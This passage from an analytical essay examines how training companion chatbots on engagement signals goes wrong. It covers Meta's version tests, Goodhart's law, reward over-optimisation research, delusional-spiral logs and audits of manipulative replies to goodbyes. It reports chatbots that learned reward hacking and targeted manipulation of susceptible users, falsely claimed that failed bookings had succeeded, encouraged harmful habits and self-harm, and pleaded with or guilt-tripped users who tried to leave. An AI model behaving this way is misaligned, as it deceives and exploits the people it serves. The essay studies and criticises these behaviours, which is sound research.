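| V11 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but in their own figures V8's breadth fell slightly, so only six did. Both improvements were statistically significant for V10, V11, V13 and V14. These are large effects for a one-week test. V11's users engaged 18% more than users of the previous version, and because users were randomly assigned, the new version very probably caused the difference.

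Some of the gains had little to do with conversation. V9 could draw pictures when users asked for them, and this feature alone increased breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, about as much as V9 gained in total. V10 began to send pictures unasked, and the team calls this the main driver of its engagement. Users may well enjoy the pictures, but a chatbot doesn't need to understand users any better to send them.

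### The failure of version 12

V12 had the highest win rate on user traffic of any version, yet depth fell by 2.9%. The fall is only just statistically significant (95% interval −5.6% to −0.2%). Still, a team relying on the reward model would have expected V12 to be its best version so far, and it was the worst of the eight.

Nie and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation, in which training pushes a proxy so far that the real goal stops improving. They say V12 learned to write replies that scored well on the kind of user conversations the reward model had been trained on but were not better in general, so its win rate on internal traffic dropped to 43.7%. The team now treats a large gap between the two win rates, or an unusually high win rate, as a warning sign. It recommends keeping win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%.

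The evidence for the gap is stronger than the evidence for the 65% limit. V12's win rates were 27 points apart, while no other version's were more than 11 apart. The 65% limit would have ruled out V11 and V14, two of the most successful versions. Nie and colleagues write that V13 to V15 kept to the limit, but V14 reached 68.1% on user traffic and had the largest gain in breadth. Only one version failed, which is too few to show where the danger begins.

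### Four biases in users' reactions

Meta decided not to use the predictors of user behaviour as rewards in reinforcement learning because V12 had failed and because the behaviour itself was biased in four ways.

The team calls the first one delayed feedback. Users tend not to press thumbs-up when a chatbot asks what they mean, but they do when it later gives a concrete answer. A predictor trained on thumbs-up therefore scores a long answer higher than a clarifying question, even when the answer was good only because the chatbot had asked first. This is bad for empathy because listeners often find out what is wrong by asking.

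Ending bias arises because people often press thumbs-up as they leave, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night. The predictor then learns to score flattery and farewells highly, and Nie and colleagues compare the result to the sycophancy that OpenAI had to remove from ChatGPT in 2025. Han and colleagues had the same problem with heart reactions. In one of their examples, a user greets the chatbot. In the reply with the higher predicted chance of a heart, the chatbot says it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day.

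A predictor of continued chatting should have the opposite fault. It would give a goodbye a low score, even when the user needs to sleep, because a farewell tends to end the conversation. Using both predictors might cancel out some of the error, but neither depends on whether the user was ready to leave.

The remaining two biases concern the conversation rather than the reply. The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and making images, so a predictor can do well by recognising the kind of conversation without judging the reply. It can also rely too heavily on how satisfied the user already seemed. Adding 0.2 to the score of every reply in a cheerful conversation makes no difference when an algorithm compares replies within that conversation. But if replies must pass a fixed threshold to become training examples, more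 of the examples will come from people who were already happy. Bias also matters if a reply can raise its score by steering an ordinary chat towards romance.

The team still uses the two predictors to rank replies in rejection sampling. This limits the damage because the ranking also depends on the reward model, but the next version still learns to imitate replies that the predictors scored highly.

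Such predictors can be badly wrong even about engagement. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied a different Meta product, an assistant that can use tools. Their classifier predicts whether a user will return within six hours. They used it to score replies from pairs of models before A/B tests, then compared the predictions with engagement over the following week. In the first batch of tests, the classifier predicted the wrong direction in all 22 comparisons between models of different capability. In the next batch, it was wrong in 31 of the 32 such comparisons where it gave a clear prediction, but it never predicted the wrong direction for models of similar capability.

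This may be because people come back sooner when the first answer didn't work. A developer who used this score to choose between a stronger and a weaker model would have picked the less engaging one almost every time. Li and colleagues corrected the problem by combining the score with three other features, including which model was more capable. The combination never predicted the wrong direction in either batch.

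### What Meta measured about its users

Nie and colleagues write that the characters serve "entertainment, social connections and well-being", but they report no measure of users' wellbeing or of empathy. The word "empathy" appears only in their review of others' research. The annotators judged which reply was more engaging, and the A/B tests measured what users did.

The closest thing to a measure of warmth is the share of replies with positive sentiment, which rose from about 45% to 60%. Nie and colleagues take this to mean that replies became more uplifting and supportive. But a language model rated only the chatbot's replies to prompts from internal testing, so users' mood could have improved or worsened. The MIT experiments also showed that making a chatbot sound happier doesn't reliably make it seem more empathetic.

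The rise in positive sentiment also doesn't explain the engagement gains. Positive sentiment rose from 47.3% for V1 to 63.0% for V8, the last version with detailed figures, but V8's A/B test found no significant improvement in breadth or depth. The biggest engagement gains came later, with V11, V13 and V14.

Other measures covered faults that annoy people, including needless refusals, walls of text and a preachy tone. Most users are surely glad to see fewer of these. But a language model might also flag a reply as preachy for suggesting that a lonely user call a friend or go to bed, in which case a lower preachiness score would be only partly an improvement.

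Meta was unusually well placed to learn whether the more engaging versions were better for people, because it had already randomly assigned large numbers of users to different versions. It could have asked a sample from each group whether they felt understood and, a month later, how lonely they were.

### The case for engagement

Engagement is some evidence of value, because nobody pays users of these apps to chat and they can leave at any time. Irvine and colleagues consider entertainment the whole purpose of a social chatbot, and on that view retention is the natural measure of success. Measuring what users do also respects their own judgement. Han and colleagues argue that trained annotators following guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities, and someone who enjoys silly role-play may reasonably object if a developer decides she should want something deeper.

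People also seem to come back more when they like the replies. Chai improved retention most by avoiding replies that users asked to replace. Han and colleagues found that, among new users of Meta AI, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of first-day replies that got a thumbs-down was associated with 7% lower odds of still being active in the second week, even after controlling for how much people chatted on the first day. They also found that replies with a high predicted chance of getting a heart often used emotionally rich, empathetic language.

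Meta also improved other things that users want while pursuing engagement. Between V2 and V8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. In side-by-side comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-4o, annotators chose V3's replies 37% of the time and V7's 46% of the time.

This evidence supports using return visits, and to a lesser extent conversation length, to measure whether people like a product. Engagement is much weaker evidence of empathy, because pictures and faster replies also increase it. Engagement can even fall because a chatbot helped someone. If it helps a woman make up with her sister and she then needs it less, both breadth and depth go down.

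Meta's researchers draw different conclusions from this. Nie and colleagues use breadth and depth as the main indicators of a version's success. Li and colleagues warn that "engagement is not user welfare", and that a return within six hours may mean the assistant was useful or that it wasn't. They recommend their predictor only for deciding which versions to test first, and "never as a launch criterion or a welfare measure".

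## Why a signal stops tracking empathy once it is optimised

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can affect a chatbot reward.

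### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Regressional Goodhart happens because selecting the highest scores also selects for luck. A conversation may be long because the chatbot understood the user or because she had a free evening, so both factors help explain the longest conversations in a log. A developer who trains on those conversations gets less empathy than the turn counts suggest. Every imperfect measure has this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, and describes this as the easiest form to deal with, because one can estimate how much of a high score is luck and discount it.

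In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. The relationship may always have been a curve that looked straight over the range of the available data, or it may itself change, as when a wind gauge reads too low in a storm. Among chats of 5 to 30 turns, the longer ones may well be more empathetic. Extending that trend would rank XiaoIce's record session of 7,151 turns as its most empathetic, but the short chats are little evidence of that.

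Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure is correlated with a goal, but acting on the measure bypasses the cause of that correlation. Suppose relaxed people chat for longer and also feel better understood. Chat length and feeling understood will be correlated in the logs, but a chatbot that ends every reply with a question lengthens the chat without relaxing anyone. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades directly.

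Adversarial Goodhart requires someone whose goals differ from those of the person who chose the measure. In a story that may not be true, officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. The Alexa Prize teams that added games to lengthen conversations responded to their incentives similarly.

### A worked model

Suppose that the length of the conversation following a reply, measured relative to the average, is

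P = E + M

where E is the reply's empathy and M is every other reason to stay, such as jokes, flirtation or boredom. Let E and M be independent and normally distributed with mean 0, and give E a variance of 1 and M a variance of 4. The correlation between P and E is then 1/√5, or about 0.45. That is much stronger than the 0.18 between length and ratings in individual conversations with one Alexa bot.

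Empathy (E) accounts for one fifth of the variance in P, so on average it supplies one fifth of any particular score, and M supplies the rest. A reply with P = 5 has an expected E of 1 and an expected M of 4. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. By itself it is wasteful but harmless, because a reply with P = 10 has an expected E of 2, so selecting for higher scores still produces more empathy.

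Now suppose that other reasons to stay are harmless in small amounts but increasingly costly in large ones, perhaps because they keep people from sleep or friends. Let the benefit to the user be

B = E − 0.05M²

Among replies with a given P, M has a mean of 0.8P and a variance of 0.8, so M² averages 0.64P² + 0.8. The expected benefit is therefore

0.2P − 0.05(0.64P² + 0.8) = 0.2P − 0.032P² − 0.04

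This peaks near P = 3.1 and turns negative above about 6. The table shows what happens if a developer draws several replies at random and uses the one with the highest P.

| Replies to choose from | Average P | Average empathy | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| 16 | 3.9 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.12 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.45 | −0.29 |

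Selecting from a few candidate replies helps users a lot, but selecting from 1,000 leaves them worse off than picking one at random, even though the signal rises at every step. Empathy rises too, so a developer who measured it directly would also miss the harm.

Whether the harm occurs depends on the coefficient on M². If it were 0.01 instead of 0.05, the peak would move to about P = 15.6, which is seven standard deviations above the mean and practically out of reach for this kind of selection. The 0.05 is invented, and nobody has measured the equivalent for a real chatbot.

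### Why an earlier correlation doesn't settle the matter

In this model, P has a correlation of 0.43 with the benefit to users before training. This correlation mostly reflects replies in the middle of P's range, but optimisation moves the chatbot towards the top. Among the 8% of replies with the highest P, the expected benefit falls as P rises, and it is negative when P is above 6. A developer could reasonably conclude from the correlation that P was a good proxy, and if she tested 1,000 ordinary replies, only about three would have a P above 6.

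Training can also change the mix of reasons people stay. If the chatbot learns new tricks that raise the variance of M from 4 to 16, the correlation between P and E falls from 0.45 to 0.24, even though empathy has not changed.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy as something that correlates with the true goal in the situations that an existing policy, the base policy, encounters. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy produces a policy that does worse on the true goal than the base policy did. In their example, a traffic engineer uses average speed as a stand-in for short commutes. The two correlate under ordinary human driving, but in their simulation the correlation broke down once self-driving cars were trained to maximise average speed.

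A close correlation between predicted and actual user reactions doesn't show what else will change once a chatbot is trained on the predictions. At Meta, Han and colleagues used a model that predicts heart reactions to score ten versions of the assistant, none of them trained directly on hearts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. When the team did train the assistant on the predictions, hearts rose as expected, but so did premature goodbyes.

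### Over-optimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this rise and fall in an experiment at OpenAI. Using people would have required a huge number of human judgements, so the researchers replaced them with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, which compared pairs of replies. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to predict the gold model's choices. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the gold model's scores along the way.

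They measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. When they picked the best of *n* replies, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

and with reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(α − β log d)

α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how strongly it does harm later. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first curve peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 replies, and returns to zero at d = 4. The researchers worked out the first formula from data on up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

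Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the downturn to extremal Goodhart. They prove that if the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, as empathy does in the worked model. The gold score fell in their experiments, so this kind of noise cannot fully explain the results. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing.

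They also calculated the benefit of stopping periodically to train a new reward model on fresh judgements, as Meta does for its characters. Under some simplifying assumptions, dividing the same amount of optimisation into *k* rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. This reduces the backfiring but leaves α unchanged, so it does not reduce regressional Goodhart.

Some newer training methods use people's choices directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also over-optimise, even after correcting for the length of replies. It also found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits them, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold model.

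The other extension concerns the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log N, K)

where N is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Extra optimisation stops paying once K exceeds roughly log N, and log N grows very slowly. Ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, and going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by about 41%. For their smallest proxy, log N fitted almost as well as its square root, but either way the returns diminish quickly.

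These experiments all treat the gold model's judgement as the truth, so they measure only the harm from predicting that judgement imperfectly. Gao and colleagues note that a mismatch between the labels and what people want would add to this harm. A company that trains on whether users continue chatting has such a mismatch. With unlimited data, its reward model would predict continuation perfectly, and the company could then optimise continuation much harder than before.

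### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

Given these curves, an obvious precaution is to keep the chatbot close to the original model with a KL penalty, as the MIT researchers did. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the original model, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

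The KL penalty depends on how unusual a reply is under the reference model, not on how harmful it is. Suppose the reference model answers 5% of goodbyes with some variant of "before you go". Raising that to 50% gives a KL divergence of only 0.83, because the reference model already writes such replies. If the trained model instead always answered with a garbled sentence that the reference model would write once in a billion times, the divergence would be 20.7. The penalty is therefore much better at preventing nonsense than at preventing fluent manipulation.

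*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a bad proxy without repairing it. It also notes that some recent training for reasoning drops the penalty. Some of that training scores answers with fixed rules, and no such rule exists for whether a reply was empathetic.

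Making the penalty stronger can also hold back improvements. *ARMOR* (2026) tested different strengths late in training, when over-optimisation starts to appear. A very strong penalty acted on all departures from the reference model alike, whether they were improvements or damage.

How much harm training does depends on how the model was trained as well as on the KL divergence. Developers sometimes reset the reference model to the latest version and continue training. In theory, *k* such rounds with a penalty of strength β produce the same model as a single round with strength β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that the proxy scores did match, but that the true reward was significantly higher with resets.

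*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can fail completely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose the chance of an error larger than *t* is 1/t². Errors above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million replies. A policy that produces them once in 1,000 replies raises its average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only about 0.01. It behaves as before the other 99.9% of the time, so it is almost no more useful than the original. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would require a KL divergence of 50.

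When errors are light-tailed and independent of the true goal, loosening the penalty makes the true goal rise without limit, if the goal itself has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open reward models looked light-tailed. Even a deliberate search for high-scoring text found nothing extreme enough to exploit while incurring only a small penalty.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that Gao and colleagues saw a decline because the errors aren't independent of the goal, and replies that fool the reward model tend to be bad in other ways. The worked model has this feature, because whatever raises M also eventually reduces the benefit. Unbiased errors can also cause problems. If a signal is exact for very good and very bad replies but noisy for mediocre ones, the most extreme scores will all belong to mediocre replies.

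Conversation length is more worrying than the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested, because its distribution on Chai's app had a very heavy tail. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that, even without any training, a measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the measure's highest values if the difference between them follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. In that case, selecting the very longest conversations could favour less empathetic ones.

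Kwa and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply directly to live chats, because it assumes that the model writes all the text that earns the reward. The user writes half of a live chat, and a chatbot can't produce a 5,000-message conversation alone. Developers can also bound the reward, as in Chai's reward model, which outputs a probability between 0 and 1, so its errors can't be heavy-tailed. But a bounded reward can still favour replies that are bad for the user.

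### When the chatbot changes the user

So far, we have assumed that the user stays the same while the chatbot finds better or worse ways to get a reaction from her. But conversation length and sentiment both come from the user, so a chatbot can also raise them by changing her.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by adding the person's state of mind, θ, to the usual reinforcement learning set-up. The reward for an action depends on θ, and the action can change θ. In the main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Each one after that scores +100. Leaving him alone scores 0. A system that maximises the sum of his reactions, scored as they occur, will convert him whenever it has at least three steps,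 since −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

The same arithmetic applies to a companion app. Imagine a woman who chats for 20 turns a day and sees her friends at weekends. The chatbot criticises her friends, and she is so annoyed that she stays away for a week, which loses it 140 turns. But she has also begun to avoid her friends, so she comes back lonelier and chats for 60 turns a day. By the eleventh day, the chatbot has had more turns than it would have had otherwise. Training can reinforce such remarks without the chatbot intending any of this, as long as it sometimes makes them and the reward counts the turns that follow.

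A reward covering one week would discourage the chatbot from doing this, while one covering a month would encourage it. Judging a chatbot over months, as XiaoIce's designers did, can discourage behaviour that eventually drives people away, but it favours behaviour that makes them need the chatbot more. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, changing a person is optimal over a long enough period if the changed person yields a higher average reward than the unchanged one ever could.

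Shortening the period doesn't fully solve the problem either. Clickbait gets an immediate reaction, but it also loses readers' trust, which becomes clear only over a longer period. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of period removes every incentive to influence people.

### Learning whom to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training would produce such strategies. The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the top sixteenth of conversations served as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples.

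In one setting, users described a harmful habit, such as gambling or drinking, to a therapy chatbot and rated it highly if it encouraged the habit. Within a few rounds the chatbot learned to do this, and it told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that her plan to take medication from work and sell it was clever. In another setting, a booking tool always failed, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

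When all users reward encouragement, a model predictably learns to encourage them. The more important experiment mixed these susceptible users with others who gave good ratings only to good advice. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Only 6.25% of all conversations were selected as thumbs-up examples, so this 2% could supply almost a third of them if their conversations received the highest ratings.

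In the main experiment, the chatbot had a description of each user that described the susceptible ones as gullible or overdependent. Williams and colleagues therefore tried less obvious cues. When the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to tell them apart by colour preference. When the users' opening messages were identical and the chatbot had to work out during the conversation who was susceptible, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

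The two safeguards tested had limited success. Adding standard safety examples barely reduced the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but the chatbot could still learn from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

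Harm of this kind is hard to spot. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little after training, and didn't change at all when only 2% of users were susceptible. In that case, someone reading 100 random conversations would expect to find about two bad ones.

No real people took part, and the researchers designed the settings so that harmful replies earned the best ratings. The results therefore show that training can produce harmful behaviour if susceptible users exist, but not how many such users there are or how often this happens in products. The harmful behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Training over longer conversations, of up to ten steps, was unstable and didn't produce noticeably more harm, so the slow influence described in the lonely user example remains untested.

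Evidence from real people is indirect. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) exposed 120 participants to manipulative and neutral replies from language models, and found that manipulation affected their behaviour even after the conversation ended. The researchers produced the manipulative replies deliberately, so this is evidence that a chatbot can change its users, but not that training on user reactions teaches it to do so. Han and colleagues did train on real users' reactions, and the most visible change they reported was a more positive and bubbly tone, which is much milder than what happened in the simulations. But they also trained with a reward for safety, and an average over a million messages could easily hide what happened to the most susceptible 2% of users.

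### Whose judgement should count

If the chatbot can change what a user wants, a developer has to decide which version of the user should judge it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers.

| Objective | Who judges the chatbot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The user at the end, looking back | Ignores any objections she had before she changed |
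| Initial reward | The user as she was at the start | Can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | The user as she would have become without the chatbot | Gives up on helping her develop further than that |
| Constrained real-time | The user at each moment, provided that the chatbot doesn't alter how she develops | May leave the chatbot almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The user now, about the next step only | Allows influence that pays off at once |
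| Privileged reward | A standard that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the standard |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every version of the user she might become | May allow only doing nothing |

A reward that adds up the user's sentiment after every message is a real-time reward. Ordinary training on human comparisons is closer to a final reward, because people judge the reply after reading it. An initial reward, which uses the preferences the user starts with, can do harm even though it sounds safer. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy client who at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on his initial preferences would encourage those patterns even after he had begun to question them.

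The last objective in the table is their own proposal. It permits influence only if every version of the user would consider the result at least as good as having no chatbot. For a companion app, a woman would have to consider herself no worse off for having it, both by the standards she had when she downloaded it and by those she has a year later. Meta's A/B tests couldn't establish this even if they included questions about wellbeing, because they compare two versions of a character and include no group without a character.

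## What long conversations contain and how heavy users fare

In the worked model of over-optimisation, M stood for every reason to keep chatting other than empathy. Researchers have looked for these reasons in the records of people who had very long chats and came to harm, and in the messages companion apps send when a user tries to leave.

### Nineteen delusional spirals

In a delusional spiral, a user develops false beliefs over many messages while the chatbot goes along with them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the logs of 19 people who had been through one. Some believed they had made impossible discoveries, such as faster-than-light travel, and others believed the chatbot was conscious. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

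Some of these 19 people answered a survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, some came through a support organisation called the Human Line Project, and journalists referred others, so they are far from a random sample. The researchers left out logs that weren't in English, were hard to process or contained no sign of delusions. GPT-4o, a general-purpose assistant that OpenAI has since replaced, accounted for 81% of the conversations, and GPT-5 for 12%.

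The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Moore and colleagues count each side's messages separately, so two messages make roughly one turn. The median conversation had 14 messages, the mean was about 82, and the longest had 5,067. One participant's log contained 31% of the messages.

That is too much text to label by hand, so the researchers read samples, drew up 28 codes for things that users and chatbots wrote, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash score how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10. A score of at least 7 counted as a match, though some codes required at least 9. People then labelled 560 messages without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with it 78% of the time, but the model found too many matches, more so for some codes than others.

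| Code | Share of messages | Flags that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or the chat | 38% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21% | 13 of 14 |
| User expresses a delusional belief | 16% | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9% | 11 of 12 |
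| User expresses romantic interest | 6% | 9 of 12 |

Each share is an average across participants and counts only messages from the side it describes. The figures for grand significance and restating are probably too high, because people rejected most of the flags they checked in those categories. The figures for romance and sentience are more reliable.

Encouraging people and restating what they said are also signs that readers look for when judging expressed empathy from text. These chatbots often did both in conversations that their users now describe as harmful. The logs contain 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot acknowledged the user's pain within its next few messages in about 66% of these cases. It discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10%. Acknowledging someone's pain therefore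 didn't guarantee that the chatbot would protect them, though the percentages are rough because most of the 69 messages came from very few people.

### Romance and the messages that remain

To find out what goes with long conversations, Moore and colleagues fitted a regression for each code:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × code + β₂ × position + error

"Code" is 1 if the message has the code and 0 otherwise, and "position" is the fraction of the conversation already over. Because the outcome is a logarithm, e^β₁ is a ratio. If β₁ were 0.8, messages with the code would be followed by about 2.2 (e^0.8) times as many messages as those without it at the same relative position.

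The ratio was above 2 when either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Claims of sentience by the chatbot also predicted much longer conversations, but the paper is inconsistent about the size of the difference. It gives the figure as more than 50% longer in the text and more than twice as long in the chart caption.

The regression shows that romantic messages tend to come from long conversations, but it can't establish that romance keeps people talking. If a conversation has N messages and a fraction *f* of them is over, N(1 − f) remain. For two messages at the same relative position, the ratio of messages remaining is therefore the ratio of the two conversations' total lengths.

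Romance could get a large positive coefficient even if it never prolonged a conversation. Suppose it takes about 100 messages to develop. It will then appear in a conversation of 400 messages but not in one of 20. Halfway through, the long conversation has 200 messages left and the short one has 10, so romance will be associated with more remaining messages. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that such topics "could promote or result from user over-engagement".

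Differences between people could produce the same pattern. Among participants who shared at least 50 conversations, the typical conversation length ranged from 6 messages for one person to 196 for another. If people who tend to have long conversations also tend to have romantic ones, length and romance would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Comparing each person's romantic conversations with their own unromantic ones would have removed this problem, but the regression pools everyone's conversations.

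The order of messages provides some evidence that the chatbots played a part. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. A chatbot that says it loves the user back gives them a reason to stay. But this, too, is a correlation, and in these exchanges the user had expressed romantic interest first.

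The study also has no logs from a comparison group of people who chatted just as much and came to no harm, so it can't show whether romance or claims of sentience are more common in harmful conversations, or what share of long conversations do harm. It does show that conversations can run to thousands of messages while the user loses touch with reality. A reward based on turn count would score these conversations very highly. Nineteen cases don't refute an average relationship between length and quality, but they show that it can fail badly in very long conversations.

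### Answering a goodbye

Routine follow-up questions also prolong some conversations. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reported that their AI companions ended every turn with one. One man told his companion that he felt a bit down. It encouraged him to describe his feelings, and after he did, he said its words had made him feel better. The companion then asked whether the feeling was "a soft warmth, or just relief", and offered to sweet-talk him for a while. The empathy may well have worked, but the extra turns came after he said he felt better.

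XiaoIce changed the subject when a user said he was going to bed. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how common such replies have become. In 200 conversations on each of six companion apps, GPT-4o posed as a user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye used emotional manipulation to keep the user from leaving.

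| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers it to 31%.

The audit doesn't show why the chatbots wrote these replies. De Freitas and colleagues point to commercial incentives, since the five apps earn money from engagement and Flourish sold no premium features at the time. That is plausible, but Flourish is a single app and differs from the others in many ways. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, some of which may be clingy because their creators wanted them to be. Two years earlier, Chai had published its method of training chatbots on whether users kept chatting,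 yet it had the lowest rate of manipulation of the five. So an app's rate of manipulation doesn't reliably indicate whether its developer rewards long conversations.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of such replies by having 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. The experimenters randomly chose Jessie's answer, and people could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these answers and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

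| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Extra seconds | Extra user messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
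| Refuses to let the user go | 13% | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |

Another 3% of the manipulative replies ignored the goodbye, a tactic the experiments left out. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics.

Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. The most effective was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." It contains no empathy, yet people who received it sent more than three extra messages on average.

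### Curiosity, anger and politeness

The extra turns don't appear to be evidence that people were enjoying the conversation. De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how curious, angry, guilty and keen to continue they had felt just after Jessie's reply, and tested which of these feelings explained the extra engagement. Curiosity partly explained the effect of the "one more thing" message. Anger partly explained the additional messages and words after all the manipulative replies, but not the extra time, which fits people sending a quick retort. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the extra engagement.

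This analysis is weaker than the experiment around it, because nobody randomly assigned the feelings and people reported them only after the chat. A follow-up with 1,160 people provides a simpler comparison. Among those who had chatted for 15 minutes, the "one more thing" message raised curiosity from 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale. Expected enjoyment of continuing was about the same with the message (57) as without it (58), even though the message produced many more turns.

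The follow-up also varied the length of the earlier chat. The message worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on a strong bond between user and chatbot.

The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the user repeated that they were leaving. Of the users, 43% answered politely, 31% were curious and 15% objected, with some doing more than one of these. One person reassured the pleading chatbot that it had been "more than enough". Each of these messages raises the turn count in the chatbot's favor, even when the user is trying to leave.

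The extra time was rarely more than a few minutes, and the participants were paid volunteers whom the experimenters had told to say goodbye. In daily use, someone who wants to sleep might be less likely to stay, and someone attached to a companion chatbot might be more likely to. The experiment is therefore better evidence that such replies can lengthen conversations than of how much they usually do.

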